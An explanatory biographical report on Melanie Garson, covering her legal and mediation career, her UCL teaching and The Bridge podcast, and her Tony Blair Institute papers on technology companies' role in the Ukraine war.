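# Melanie Garson: Career in Law, University Teaching and Technology Policy

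## Who Melanie Garson is, and her early work in peacebuilding and law

Melanie Garson is a British-qualified solicitor, mediator and academic. A solicitor is a lawyer in England and Wales who advises clients and prepares their cases, and a mediator is a neutral person who helps others negotiate but cannot impose a result. She specialises in conflict resolution and tech geopolitics, which is how control of technology shifts power among states, and between states and companies. She is an Associate Professor at University College London (UCL), where she has taught since 2010. She is also the Ada Lovelace Adjunct Fellow in Technology Geopolitics at a British think tank, according to *Melanie Garson*, the Council on Geostrategy's profile of her. Two other roles are each supported by only one undated page. *Dr. Melanie Garson*, a biography from the Jio Institute, a university in India, says she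 directs research at the cyber-security group ISTARI, and the notes to *The Sixth Domain*, an episode of the podcast The Outside Context, describe her as the founder of GeopolitIQ.

Garson no longer works at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), a not-for-profit that publishes policy papers and advises governments. Tech Show London's *Melanie Garson*, a speaker page for a session on 5 March 2026, describes her UCL post in the present tense and her four years at TBI in the past tense. Many older biographies are still online, including OpenUK's *Dr Melanie Garson*, which lists her as leading TBI's work on cyber policy, and the Pinsker Centre's *Dr. Melanie Garson*, which lists the TBI job alongside her former UCL title of lecturer.

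Most public information about her career comes from biographies like these, which speakers normally supply to event organisers and which are often undated. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. For example, IT Arena's *Melanie Garson*, from a 2025 technology conference, and MWC Barcelona's *Melanie Garson* describe her legal work in almost identical words, so they are probably based on the same text. The Jio Institute biography gives by far the most detail about the years before UCL. It is the only one that lists her four posts in peacebuilding and international affairs, but it doesn't date them.

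### Education and the route into law

Garson's first degree was a BA in Oriental Studies at Girton College, Cambridge. Cambridge has since renamed the subject Asian and Middle Eastern Studies. Students learn one or more of the region's languages and study the related history and culture. The Jio Institute biography does not list which languages she took.

She then took a master's in law and diplomacy at the Fletcher School in Medford, Massachusetts, specialising in conflict resolution and negotiation. Fletcher is the graduate school of international affairs at Tufts University. Despite the name, the degree does not entitle anyone to practise law. For that she needed the next item on her list, a postgraduate diploma in law. (A doctorate from UCL came as well.)

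England and Wales have never required solicitors to hold a law degree. When Garson qualified, a graduate of another subject normally started with a one-year conversion course covering the core subjects of a law degree, such as contract, crime, property, trusts and constitutional law. They then spent a year on the Legal Practice Course, which taught the practical skills of procedure and drafting, and two years as a trainee, usually in a law firm, before they could join the roll of solicitors. A centralised examination with two years of work experience began to replace this route in 2021.

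Garson's diploma in law was almost certainly a conversion course, since "diploma in law" was the usual name for one. She practised before joining UCL and was teaching there by 2010. If she trained for four years before practising, she started the course in about 2005 at the latest, and possibly much earlier.

### Four posts in peacebuilding and international affairs

Two of the four organisations were in Israel and two in New York. The Jio Institute biography gives Garson's title at two of them and only her department at the others. It does not make clear the order of the posts, or whether they all came before her legal career.

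Garson worked in the people-to-people department of the Economic Cooperation Foundation (ECF), an Israeli think tank that designs policies meant to lead to a two-state solution. Much of its work is discreet, and it offers Israelis, Palestinians and officials from neighbouring states a place to talk away from the press. The ECF credits itself with launching the Oslo peace process, the contacts that led Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization to recognise each other in 1993.

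The "people-to-people" programme arose from the Oslo negotiators' worry that they were making an agreement between leaders whose populations remained hostile. In the Interim Agreement of September 1995, Israel and the PLO undertook to build up dialogue between ordinary Israelis and Palestinians, with Norway's help. Endresen (2001), who coordinated the programme for its first year or so, describes it in *Contact and Cooperation*. An Israeli and a Palestinian organisation had to propose and carry out each project together. Planning groups from the two sides and a Norwegian secretariat chose among the proposals, and a committee representing the three governments then reviewed their choices. By mid-2000 the programme had funded about 130 projects, with an average grant of $20,000, in youth work, adult seminars, culture, the environment, media and school twinning.

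According to Endresen, nobody used the term for Israeli-Palestinian dialogue before the 1995 agreement. If the ECF's department already had its name when Garson worked there, she was there after the agreement. She may not have worked on the official programme, however, because the label soon spread to all work of this kind.

The work was hard to do well, partly because the two sides wanted different things from it. Many Israelis had hoped for coexistence for its own sake, while most Palestinians' first political aim was sovereignty, which friendly contact did not bring any closer. A change of government in Israel in May 1996 then limited the programme mainly to private organisations, although Norway had hoped to involve ministries and other state bodies too.

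Garson was Director of Development and New Programmes at the Centre for Jewish Arab Economic Development. "Development" in her title could have meant either fundraising or economic development. The centre worked mostly inside Israel, on the gap in income and opportunity between Jewish citizens and Arab citizens, who made up a fifth of the population. Sarah Kreimer, an American immigrant, founded it. Her co-director, Helmi Kittani, had left a career at Bank Hapoalim after the bank promoted him, then withdrew the promotion a week later because he was an Arab.

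The centre gave Arab businesses technical advice, helped them find capital, and encouraged Jews and Arabs to own firms together. In its eleventh year, its directors visited California to thank donors and told J. Weekly, a Jewish newspaper in the San Francisco area, that the centre had helped 230 businesses open in the previous year, creating 500 jobs. These are the centre's own figures. One family won a contract to supply baklava to the airline El Al. Some Arab towns had paid three times as much for state land as nearby Jewish towns, and the centre helped persuade the government to set prices by region.

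A few years later, Israel21c's *Economic development center boosting Israeli Arab businesses* reported that about 1,000 women had completed the centre's course for Arab women entrepreneurs, and several hundred of them had started businesses. By then the centre also sponsored a Palestinian-Israeli business forum. A forum of the same name was one of only three larger projects that the Norwegian-backed programme had funded by mid-2000. If they were the same forum, two of Garson's employers had supported the same project.

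In New York, Garson was Director of Communications for Peaceworks LLC. This was very probably the food company that Daniel Lubetzky founded in 1994, soon after leaving Stanford Law School. The name, legal form and city match, although no source directly links Garson to Lubetzky. PeaceWorks sold food that people on opposite sides of a conflict had to cooperate to make. Its "Moshe & Ali" spreads came from a plant in northern Israel that bought some of its ingredients from Palestinians in Ramallah. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mideast Peace Recipe* reported in 1998 that the number of American shops stocking the spreads had grown from 30 to 3,100. Stanford Magazine's *Make Food, Not War* (2000) put the company's retailers at 5,000 and also listed products from Mexico and South Africa.

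The idea behind the company was that partners who profit from a relationship gain a reason to keep it, and that working together weakens stereotypes. *Making peace work*, in Daily News Egypt, explains this theory at length and calls the company "not-only-for-profit". Its author worked for OneVoice, a peace movement that Lubetzky also founded, so the article is best read as the company's case for itself.

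The spreads sold well in the United States, but people disputed at the time whether this kind of trade did anything for peace. Egypt's ambassador to Washington told The Christian Science Monitor, "It is not these sauces that will create peace." He thought only governments could restart the talks, and that cooperation would come afterwards. Lubetzky admitted that new ventures had become very difficult because Arab firms feared for their safety if they dealt openly with Israelis, and he would not give details of an Egyptian glassmaker he had brought together with an Israeli partner. He claimed only to have provided jobs and "touched some lives". Kreimer took a similar view of her own centre, telling Israel21c that full economic integration would have to wait for a peace agreement. But some of the joint textile projects that had come out of her centre's forum kept going through the violence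 of the early 2000s, when many others froze. The evidence supports the modest claim that commerce can keep some relationships alive through a conflict but does little to end it.

The fourth body, the United Nations Association of the USA, is a membership organisation that builds support for the United Nations among Americans. It has long worked with schools, notably through Model UN, in which students act as national delegates and negotiate resolutions. Garson worked in its education programmes department in New York, but her title there is not on record.

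### Freshfields, and three ways to settle a dispute

Before joining UCL, Garson practised as a solicitor at Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, a large international law firm with its origins in London, which now trades simply as Freshfields. The biographies disagree slightly about where in the firm she sat. The Jio Institute has the Dispute Resolution department, and within it the Commercial Disputes Group, while MWC Barcelona has "International Disputes". They agree on the work:

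- Commercial disputes are quarrels between businesses, most often over contracts.
- Public international law is the law that governs states, including the treaties they sign. It reaches a commercial firm when, for example, a foreign investor brings a claim against a government under an investment treaty.
- International arbitration is private judgment of a cross-border dispute by people the parties have agreed to accept.
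- In a corporate investigation, lawyers look into suspected wrongdoing inside a company, such as bribery, often in several countries at once.

She also taught mediation and negotiation techniques, though it is unclear whether she taught colleagues, clients or others. None of the biographies names a client or a case, or gives the years she spent at the firm. The firm's own description in Chambers' *International Arbitration*, a guide that ranks law firms, gives a sense of the scale of such work. It lists about 150 arbitration specialists and cases worth more than $90 billion in a single year, though these figures are recent and not from Garson's time there.

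An invented case shows how the methods differ. A company in Leeds sells 200 water pumps to a farming co-operative in Morocco for £1 million. Forty of them fail in the first month. The co-operative holds back £300,000, and the company wants its money.

If the contract sends disputes to the English courts, the company can sue, which is called litigation. A judge whom neither side chose hears the evidence, normally in public, and decides who owes what. The judgment binds both sides, and the loser can appeal only with permission.

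If the contract instead has an arbitration clause, one or three arbitrators decide the dispute, and the parties have a say in picking them. The hearing is private. Their award is also binding, and a court will overturn it only on narrow grounds, such as a seriously unfair procedure. The main practical advantage is enforcement abroad. Under a 1958 treaty, the New York Convention, courts in more than 170 countries will enforce an award made in another member state, which matters to the Leeds company if everything the co-operative owns is in Morocco.

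The two sides may also call in a mediator, before or during either of those proceedings. The mediator talks to each side, often in separate rooms, but does not decide the dispute. Here she learns that sand is clogging the pumps and that the company badly wants more customers in the region. The company offers to fit filters for free, and the co-operative agrees to pay £250,000 and show the repaired pumps to its neighbours. A judge working out who owed what would be very unlikely to arrive at that bargain. The agreement becomes a binding contract only when both sides sign it, and until then either can leave and go back to the judge or the arbitrators.

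Freshfields' own lawyers describe mediation in much this way. In *Investor-state mediation*, Noury, Thomas and Lingard define it as a "third-party facilitated negotiation controlled by the parties". They expect it to become more common in disputes between investors and states, where critics say arbitration is slow and expensive and pushes each side into an all-or-nothing position.

The Council on Geostrategy calls Garson a "qualified solicitor", which refers to her training and does not mean that she takes clients now. She is also an accredited mediator. In England and Wales, the law does not restrict who can use that title, and private training bodies grant accreditation after a course and an assessment. Her biographies do not name the body that accredited her or give the year.

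The clearest public evidence of Garson's work as a mediator comes from UCL. *How to disagree... well and safely*, published by the Universities and Colleges Employers Association in March 2026, includes an account of the university's work on difficult conversations that names her as one of UCL's expert mediators. She also applies mediation techniques to public debate on The Bridge, a podcast that UCL makes with its students' union, where guests discuss their disagreements without having to agree a settlement. Students' Union UCL says she steers guests who disagree about subjects such as eating meat or national service towards listening, reflecting and finding common ground. She does the same in the second series, which covers subjects including asylum and whether Britain should rejoin the European Union.

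## Teaching conflict resolution and security at University College London

Garson has taught in UCL's Department of Political Science since 2010. For part of that time she was a Lecturer (Teaching), a title UCL gives to academics who mainly teach rather than do research. By November 2022, when she appeared on a UCL podcast about the war in Ukraine, she was an Associate Professor, the rank between lecturer and full professor. The promotion probably came while she was also working at TBI, because the Pinsker Centre lists her lecturer title alongside her TBI job.

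The description of her subject has changed too. Biographies from her TBI years, such as the one MIT Technology Review used for an event in 2024, give her field as "International Conflict Resolution & International Security". The Council on Geostrategy now lists security first, and the Jio Institute leaves conflict resolution out of her title. She probably made the change herself, and it matches the direction of her work.

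### Research on peace agreements

Garson holds a doctorate from UCL. Her paper "Realising Reconciliation" was on the programme of a conference in Leeds in September 2014, and the Conflict Research Society's *Book of Abstracts, Alphabetical Order* (2014) includes her summary of it.

The paper was about why some peace agreements last and others collapse. Negotiators who want a deal to hold often add practical safeguards, such as a demilitarised zone or a promise by an outside power to enforce the terms. They tend to mention reconciliation, meaning efforts to change how the two sides see each other, only in the preamble, and charities and community groups take it up after the leaders have signed. Garson argued that this was a mistake, because hostile stereotypes help to restart conflicts, as does the commitment that people and institutions have built up to the fight itself. She argued that an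 agreement should last longer if it formally binds the parties to work on both.

To test this, she built a dataset of 213 agreements signed between 1945 and 2011 in 34 of the world's most intractable conflicts. She recorded what each reconciliation clause contained, how much reconciliation work took place, who started it and how strong civil society was. In her first tests, agreements with clear commitments to reconciliation were less likely to break down. The effect was strongest for non-violent breakdown, where presumably a party abandoned the terms without returning to war.

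The summary doesn't give the size of the effect, and the relationship may not be causal. Enemies who can agree on a reconciliation clause may already be less hostile than those who can't. If so, the clause is a sign of good prospects for peace and may do little to improve them. The dataset also averages about six agreements per conflict, so many of its entries are repeat agreements between the same opponents, which provide less evidence than 213 unrelated cases would.

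The Israeli-Palestinian agreement of 1995, an example from Garson's old field, shows why she counted activity as well as clauses. The agreement contained such a clause, but it was a weak test of her idea because the people-to-people programme that followed had given out only about $2.6 million by mid-2000, a few months before large-scale violence returned.

Researchers present conference papers to get criticism of early work, then usually submit a fuller version to a journal, where anonymous specialists decide whether it is good enough to print. By contrast, the policy papers Garson later wrote at TBI recommend action to governments, and the institute publishes them itself.

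### The course on cyberwarfare and robots

In 2016, two years after the Leeds conference, Garson founded the course "From Cyberwarfare to Robots: The Future of Conflict in the Digital Age", according to TLV Sparks's *Dr. Melanie Garson*, a speaker biography for an Israeli technology summit. Her biographies call it her flagship course and describe its subject as the connection between disruptive technology and "building defence and resilience", meaning how new technology changes the ways people fight and how a society can protect itself and recover.

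Two events from around the time she founded it show how wide that subject is. In December 2015 hackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The companies restored power within hours, largely because engineers could still drive to the substations and close the switches by hand. A more modern grid with no manual controls might have stayed without power longer.

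The other event happened in northern Iraq in October 2016, when Kurdish fighters shot down an Islamic State drone the size of a model aeroplane and took it away to examine. It exploded and killed two of them. Until then, armed drones had belonged mainly to rich states, but this one had been made cheaply by a militant group.

Both cases are difficult for anyone trained in peace agreements. A demilitarised zone keeps two armies apart, but it can't stop someone in another country from breaking into a power company's computers. A ceasefire is also hard to police when the attacker denies responsibility, or when the weapon began as a hobbyist's toy. Cyberwarfare was therefore connected to Garson's earlier subject, since it undermines some of the standard tools for ending wars.

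Educations.com's *University College London (UCL)* lists the course as an option on UCL's master's degree in security studies. Students must take International Peace and Security and a module on violent and non-violent conflict, and write a dissertation. Alternatives to Garson's course include Terrorism, War and International Law, and Governing Divided Societies.

She founded it several years before her four years at TBI, so her interest in technology predates the policy job. The teaching may well have helped her get the job.

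### Negotiation, tech diplomacy and the Treasury

Garson also teaches international negotiation, which she studied at the Fletcher School. The subject usually begins with the difference between a position, which is what someone demands, and an interest, which is why they demand it. For example, two states may demand the same strip of border land, one because it fears invasion and the other because its people have holy sites there. Their positions are incompatible, but a deal that removes troops and lets pilgrims in could satisfy both interests. In international talks, each negotiator also has to win support for the deal at home from a parliament, an army or an electorate.

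Her other subject, tech diplomacy, is the conduct of foreign relations over technology. It includes talks between governments, for instance about who may buy advanced chips, and direct dealings between governments and technology companies, almost as if the companies were foreign powers. Denmark made the idea famous in 2017 by sending an ambassador to Silicon Valley, reasoning that a few firms there now affected Danes' lives more than many of the countries where Denmark kept an embassy. Critics worry that such posts flatter the companies, and that treating a company as an equal may make ministers forget that a government can pass laws that bind companies operating on its territory, but not foreign states.

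While at TBI, Garson was on the advisory council of the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy at Purdue University in the United States.

Outside UCL, she teaches what her biographies call "problem-solving for policymaking" to officials at HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry. The phrase normally means training officials to identify the cause of a problem before choosing a policy to fix it. According to her Jio Institute biography, she has taught at the Treasury for five years. That biography was written after she left TBI, so the teaching probably began in 2020 or later.

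Within her department she is Director for Careers and Alumni, and organises its annual Political Science Careers Week.

### Disagreeing Well

"Disagreeing Well" is UCL's campaign to help people argue about difficult subjects without falling out. In its account for UCEA, UCL credits Garson and another mediator, Mia Forbes Pirie, with shaping much of the thinking behind the campaign. Garson had already moderated many events at London universities for the Pinsker Centre, which brings speakers on foreign affairs to students.

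The campaign's podcast, The Bridge, had six episodes in its first series and began a second on 7 May 2026. A student introduces a question and two guests who disagree about it. Garson then leads the discussion, and at the end she and the student talk about how it went.

*Does Populism threaten democracy?* opened the second series of The Bridge. The guests were Marc Froese, a political scientist at Burman University in Canada, and Frank Furedi, an emeritus professor of sociology at the University of Kent. Populism is politics that sets ordinary people against an elite. Froese said it was a way of framing a message and could protect or damage democracy. Furedi called it democracy in action and said the real danger came from anti-populists, who doubt that ordinary people can decide things for themselves. Both guests had written books on populism, and Garson remarked before the discussion that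 people find it harder to move from a position they have defended in public.

Before discussing populism, Garson asked Froese and Furedi whether they had ever spoken and what they knew about each other. They had not spoken before, but Froese had read Furedi's work as a graduate student. Furedi had written chapters about people who dislike populists, and Garson replied that this meant he had written about Froese.

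Next she told each of them to ask the other something unrelated to the topic. Furedi more or less ignored this and asked whether Brexit had been democracy in action. Froese said that it absolutely had, and that he did not consider himself an anti-populist at all. The question was useful because it showed that Froese was not quite the type of opponent Furedi had come to argue with. Froese then asked Furedi when and why he had retired, and Furedi told him about the books he wanted to finish before he died.

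Furedi had said earlier that he wanted to understand how his critics reached their views, and Garson returned to the subject by inviting him to put that to Froese as a question. Furedi asked why people judge populists more harshly than liberals or conservatives who make the same mistakes. Froese agreed that this sometimes happens, and compared it to supporting a team. When Furedi complained that people had called him a fascist, and a racist for voting for Brexit, Garson asked Froese whether anything similar had happened to him. Froese said that two members of Canada's main left-wing party had attacked his book in a national newspaper, which gave the two guests a grievance in common.

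Garson then asked each man where the hostility came from, and asked Furedi what he would change about the original question. He wanted to talk about freedom and self-censorship. She suggested that the disagreement was perhaps less about populism than about how people value democracy, and the conversation turned to that subject.

This did not resolve the disagreement. Froese said rich and powerful politicians use populism to stay in office, and gave Donald Trump and Viktor Orbán as examples. Furedi replied that the demand for new parties comes from voters, whoever then exploits it. Near the end, Froese suggested that people in public life may not censor themselves enough. Furedi strongly disagreed, saying he would rather hear offensive opinions than drive them underground. This was probably the sharpest disagreement of the conversation, and Garson had no time left to work on it.

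Froese said he now understood a colleague with views like Furedi's a little better. Furedi said he needed to make his arguments clearer. He had also criticised the Trump administration for attacking censorship elsewhere and then censoring people itself. Neither man changed his mind about populism, but Garson was pleased with the result. She said afterwards that preconceptions often block a conversation, so she gets people to name them and set them aside, and then has them diagnose the problem together.

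The case was fairly easy for a mediator because both men argue for a living, had agreed to take part, and did not stand to lose money or territory. The student host, Marva Khalid, concluded that disagreeing well "isn't about finding common ground" and is more about disagreeing without contempt. Her conclusion describes the episode better than the aim stated in the series trailer, to "build consensus, not conflict".

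Garson varies her methods between episodes. According to Students' Union UCL, the guests in the discussion of national service had to summarise each other's views before replying, which makes it harder to attack something the other person never said. For an episode on whether AI is destroying education, she looked for the interests behind each position, much as a negotiator would. One guest, Dan Fitzpatrick, was thinking as a parent who wanted his children ready for the future. The other, John Warner, wanted to protect the effort of writing because he believes that is where the learning happens.

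The episode notes in UCL's *The Bridge* also suggest a weakness in the approach. Fitzpatrick and Warner agreed that schools too often put grades ahead of learning. Two guests who disagreed about net zero, the target of adding no more greenhouse gas to the air than is taken out, agreed that political and economic structures keep society dependent on fossil fuels. In both cases the guests shared a complaint about something larger than the question they had come to discuss. People can agree on such a complaint without conceding anything, and the original question stays unresolved. The guests in an episode on international students came closer to a practical proposal. They still disagreed about whether Britain should cap the numbers, but both wanted universities, government and local residents to manage growth together.

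## The Tony Blair Institute and the papers on technology companies in the Ukraine war

For about four years, Garson taught at UCL while working at the Tony Blair Institute, where she set up its cyber policy work. Tony Blair, Britain's prime minister from 1997 to 2007, founded the institute in 2016 and chairs it without pay. It is much bigger than most think tanks. Its *Financial Statements and Reports* (2025) give a turnover of $161.3 million for 2024, an average of 786 employees and a presence in more than 40 countries. Most of its projects help governments use technology. Garson advised governments and wrote papers. According to MWC Barcelona, she covered cyber resilience, the politics of the internet and of space, AI, data governance and the rise of technology companies as geopolitical actors.

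Garson probably joined the Institute in late 2020 or early 2021 and left around the end of 2024. The exact months are not public, but MIT Technology Review's 2024 biography lists the job as current, and the MWC Barcelona biography, online by the end of January 2025, lists it as past. In November 2022 she was Cyber Policy Lead and acting director of the Internet Policy Unit. By 2024 her title was Cyber Policy and Tech Geopolitics Lead. Cybertech Israel uses that title for all four years, although she did not hold it throughout. International Security Expo calls her a former senior adviser, which is probably a description and not another title.

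TBI's largest known donor is the foundation of Larry Ellison, who founded the software company Oracle. Geoghegan and Bulman (2025) reported in *Inside the Tony Blair Institute*, a New Statesman investigation, that the foundation had given or pledged at least £257 million since 2021. Agência Pública, a Brazilian newsroom, divides the money into $130 million from 2021 to 2023 and $218 million in later pledges. Some of the 29 current and former staff interviewed for the New Statesman investigation said the money had produced a culture of enthusiasm for AI that amounted to lobbying for Oracle, and two recalled that sections on risk had been removed from their draft reports.

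TBI denies promoting the commercial interests of Oracle or any other supplier, and says in its *Frequently asked questions* that it does not lobby governments for outside partners or change its views to suit funders. There is no evidence that donors influenced Garson's work. Geoghegan and Bulman do not mention her or her papers. The text of *Disrupters and Defenders* (2022), her main paper on technology companies, names Oracle only once, in a list of companies that signed a cyber-security pledge in 2018.

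### What the companies did, layer by layer

TBI published *Disrupters and Defenders* on 10 May 2022, eleven weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Garson wrote it with Pete Furlong, an analyst at the institute, according to *Global Tech Companies and the War in Ukraine* (2022), an episode of the podcast UCL Uncovering Politics in which she discussed the paper. Garson and Furlong looked at the whole internet stack, from undersea cables and satellites up to websites and apps, whereas political arguments about technology companies had mostly been about social media.

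The lowest layer is the physical equipment that carries data, which can be easy to break. When a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's undersea cable in January 2022, full service took nearly five weeks to return. In Ukraine, hackers disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network as the invasion began, and the fighting cut fibre cables on land. Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, offered an alternative to the damaged networks. Ukraine received 5,000 terminals, 3,667 donated by SpaceX and 1,333 funded by the American aid agency USAID.

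Garson and Furlong treated Starlink as a case of corporate speed, because Musk had responded within two days to a request tweeted by Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister. But SpaceX had already been working with Ukraine for several weeks before the invasion and was waiting for official approval, according to Schroeder (2025) in *Building the digital front line*, an Atlantic Council study that draws on interviews with technology executives. SpaceX's president said the company took Fedorov's tweet as permission.

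Other companies in this layer acted against Russia. Cogent and Lumen, two American firms that carry internet traffic over long distances, stopped serving Russian networks. Russian operators found other routes, so people there stayed online, but the extra congestion affected connections as far away as Tajikistan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which had no part in the war.

The next layer is security. On the eve of the invasion, Microsoft discovered FoxBlade, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine's digital infrastructure. It later detected more than 237 operations against Ukraine by at least six groups aligned with the Russian state. Garson and Furlong did not separate serious attacks from minor ones, so the total is better evidence of the attackers' activity than of the damage Microsoft prevented. Google gave more than 150 websites, including those of news publishers and human-rights groups,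 free protection against attacks that flood a site with traffic until it stops working.

Microsoft and Amazon also helped Ukrainian organisations move data and software from machines inside the country to cloud data centres abroad, so government records could survive a missile strike on the computers that had held them. This too depended on the state, because Ukrainian law had barred the government from using cloud services. Schroeder notes that parliament lifted the ban only days before the invasion.

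Access, the level above security, includes content-distribution networks, which keep copies of websites on servers around the world so that pages load quickly. Fastly had only about 5 per cent of the market, but its failure in June 2021 disrupted Amazon, Reddit, CNN and British government sites. After the invasion, Fastly stopped working with Russian companies altogether. Cloudflare, which had 80 per cent of the market by Garson and Furlong's figures, suspended its paid services in Russia but kept the free ones running, arguing that the Russian government would celebrate if it left.

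Cloudflare reasoned that ordinary Russians needed a way to reach independent information. Russian demand for virtual private networks, which let people get round blocks on websites, peaked on 14 March 2022 at 2,692 per cent above its average. ProtonVPN waived its fees for Russian customers, who could no longer easily pay because of sanctions.

The top layer is information. Meta, TikTok, YouTube's owner Alphabet and several other companies restricted the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in Europe, and in some cases worldwide. Meta and Twitter quickly removed a fake video of President Zelensky surrendering. Russia blocked Facebook and Twitter in return, and Twitter opened a version of its site on the dark web, which requires special software to reach and is harder to censor.

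Not all of this was the companies' own choice. *Ukraine one year on*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes the restrictions on RT and Sputnik as following European Union sanctions, and adds that Russia partly evaded them through new web addresses and subsidiaries. The platforms deserve less credit for these restrictions than for measures they took voluntarily.

Garson and Furlong concluded that the companies had helped tip the balance of power. They also wrote that hard power would decide the war, and that the extent of the companies' effect on it would become clear only later. Their paper is a good catalogue of what companies did in the first weeks, but it has much less evidence about the effect of each action.

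### Why Garson thought goodwill was not enough

The companies were acting case by case, sometimes on one person's decision, and nobody could be sure they would do the same next time. They also made mistakes. Meta temporarily allowed some calls for violence against Russians, including President Putin, then narrowed the exception after Russia accused it of spreading hatred. Meta was under particular scrutiny because critics had accused it of helping to incite genocide against the Rohingya in Myanmar.

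Some of the technology companies' decisions carried risks either way. Live traffic data on Google Maps had helped outsiders spot Russian troops moving towards the border, but it could also show Russia where Ukrainian soldiers or crowds of civilians were, so Google switched it off in Ukraine. A platform that deletes violent images protects its users but may also destroy evidence of war crimes.

Many chief executives said they had acted out of moral duty. Garson did not object to that, but she told UCL Uncovering Politics that picking conflicts according to individual conscience was destabilising. She gave sanctions as an example of how good intentions could work against government policy. If governments want to increase pressure on Russia gradually, a sudden exit by every technology company leaves them much less to apply later and may send Russia to Chinese suppliers.

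Garson and Furlong wanted each company to write and publish a policy on how it would behave in a geopolitical crisis, and to set up a crisis board of senior decision-makers and experts to apply it. Meta had already created a special operations centre for Ukraine. They also wanted an independent self-regulatory board, with members from every layer of the stack, so that companies would not undermine one another. They wanted governments to put more technology expertise into their foreign ministries. Garson said that diplomats who don't understand technology can miss the importance of obscure negotiations over internet standards, which could split the internet into incompatible parts.

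The most ambitious proposal was the Digital Infrastructure Defence Alliance (DIDA). In April 2022 the United States and about 60 partners had signed the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, a statement of support for an open and secure global network. DIDA would have turned the statement into an organisation whose members would guarantee the security of one another's internet infrastructure, coordinate regulation, invest in internet access for people who lacked it, and deal jointly with technology companies.

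Garson compared the alliance to NATO, whose members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. If a member lost its connection, the others would restore it. She thought this would particularly help countries that depend on Chinese equipment but don't share China's aims. Such a country may be afraid to vote against China in an international body, and a promise of backup would make it freer to do so. The alliance was therefore meant to compete with China for influence as well as to repair cables.

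Its members could not have kept that promise alone, because private companies own many of the cables and satellites. Garson accepted that companies would have to take part in the discussions, but neither she nor the paper explained what would oblige a company to help or who would pay it, questions that became urgent a few months later.

### Support or regulation?

Emily McTernan, the UCL academic who hosted the podcast, asked why unelected companies should have so much influence over a war and who they were accountable to. She suggested that the international community should perhaps control them rather than offer support while they wrote their own policies.

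Garson replied that she was not arguing against regulation. She said governments needed rules on competition, content moderation and online safety, and already had some. But companies had acted faster in Ukraine than governments usually can, and she wanted to use that speed for the public good. She thought this required both regulation and a partnership in which each side knew what the other would do and could say when a company was going too far.

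This answers the suggestion that she wanted companies left alone, but it is less convincing on accountability. The rules she listed mostly govern how companies treat customers and competitors, and would not settle whether a satellite company may withdraw from a war. Under her proposals, the company would still decide, though a published policy would make its decision easier to predict and a crisis board might make it wiser.

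### After Musk's threat to stop paying

In October 2022 Musk threatened to stop paying for Starlink in Ukraine. He soon backed down, but the Ukrainian army still relied on the service. The Tony Blair Institute's *Software and Hard War*, published on 18 November 2022, warned that no workable replacement could be ready within a year. The Chinese manufacturer DJI, whose consumer drones both armies were flying, had also halted sales to Russia and Ukraine. The institute concluded that a country's sovereignty could come to depend on "the whim of an individual CEO".

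This paper has no byline naming Garson, so this report attributes it to the institute. It cites *Disrupters and Defenders* as earlier work and builds on its proposals. DIDA's members would now also promise to fill gaps in one another's supplies of critical technology, either themselves or with companies. The paper also makes a more specific case for crisis boards, criticising the negotiation of military agreements on Twitter.

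Much of the paper is about how armies obtain technology. Ukraine was combining commercial drones, satellite internet and volunteer programmers faster than Russia could, but each had a weakness. Military software often relies on open-source code, which many people help to write and anyone, including an enemy, can inspect for flaws. In 2021 a flaw in one such tool, Log4j, exposed 44 per cent of corporate networks worldwide to attack. TBI recommended closer ties between armies, universities and technology companies, and cited Israel as the model.

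Garson did sign the next paper, *Harnessing the Power of Tech Companies for the Hyperconnected Battlefield* (Furlong and Garson, 2023), which techUK, the trade association for Britain's technology industry, published on 20 January 2023. It repeats several passages of the November paper almost word for word, which suggests that Furlong, Garson or both had also worked on that paper. Writing for a new audience, they urged Britain to bring the signatories of the internet declaration together in DIDA, to press companies to adopt crisis policies, and to build closer links between its armed forces and commercial technology firms.

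Both later pieces leave out the self-regulatory board from May 2022 without explaining why. Musk's threat had made it look less useful, because voluntary coordination can do little about a company that no longer wants to take part.

In June 2023 the Pentagon finally dealt with the funding problem in the ordinary way, by giving SpaceX a contract to provide Starlink in Ukraine. But SpaceX had also restricted the use of Starlink near the front and with drones, and its president said the company had never intended it for offensive purposes. With a policy of the kind Garson wanted, published in advance, Ukrainian commanders would at least have known where the limits were.

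### How the argument has held up

Later researchers agree that the companies mattered. Bassett's *Silicon Shadow* (2024) calls their part in Ukraine's cyber resilience decisive. *Big Tech's Role in the Ukraine War* (2025), the Center for Military Studies' summary of research by Tobias Liebetrau and Jeppe Jacobsen, suggests that Ukraine might have lost the war without the companies.

It is harder to say how much the companies contributed to Russia's failure online. Schroeder cites work by Justin Sherman, a specialist in Russian cyber operations, who also blames poor coordination with the rest of the Russian military, limited resources and rivalry between agencies. Even the Viasat attack did less harm than it might have, because Ukraine had other means of communication. Garson and Furlong wrote too early to weigh these explanations, and their claim about the balance of power was probably too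 confident for the evidence they had.

The papers' claims about the weakness of improvised help were better supported. The executives Schroeder interviewed said Ukrainian offices sent the same request to several companies, which then duplicated one another's work. Dozens of company representatives had trouble finding out whether their help had been effective. American and European companies said they could not support Ukraine indefinitely without government money.

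The companies' motives also support Garson's warning about consistency. Nearly every executive told Schroeder that the war had an unusually clear right and wrong side. Helping also benefited the companies, which could test products in combat, study Russian hacking methods at close range and improve their reputations. They had fairly little business to lose by taking sides. Of 18 American technology companies that gave direct help with the fighting or with essential services, none had significant economic ties to Russia.

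Few of those conditions would hold in a war involving China, where many of the same companies manufacture or sell. Garson had asked on the podcast whether companies would intervene in every conflict, and how they would choose. Crisis Group's *Tech Companies Are Fighting for Ukraine* (2023), an opinion article, discussed the same question, and Schroeder's interviews suggest that what companies did in Ukraine is a poor predictor of what they would do in other wars.

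The evidence on crisis boards is mixed. They can speed up a company's response to a mistake but may not prevent the next one. An internal task force at Google reviewed its products for potential harm and handled decisions such as the one on traffic data. Yet in November 2024 Ukrainian defence officials accused Google Maps of revealing military positions after an update, and Google had to contact the government to resolve the issue.

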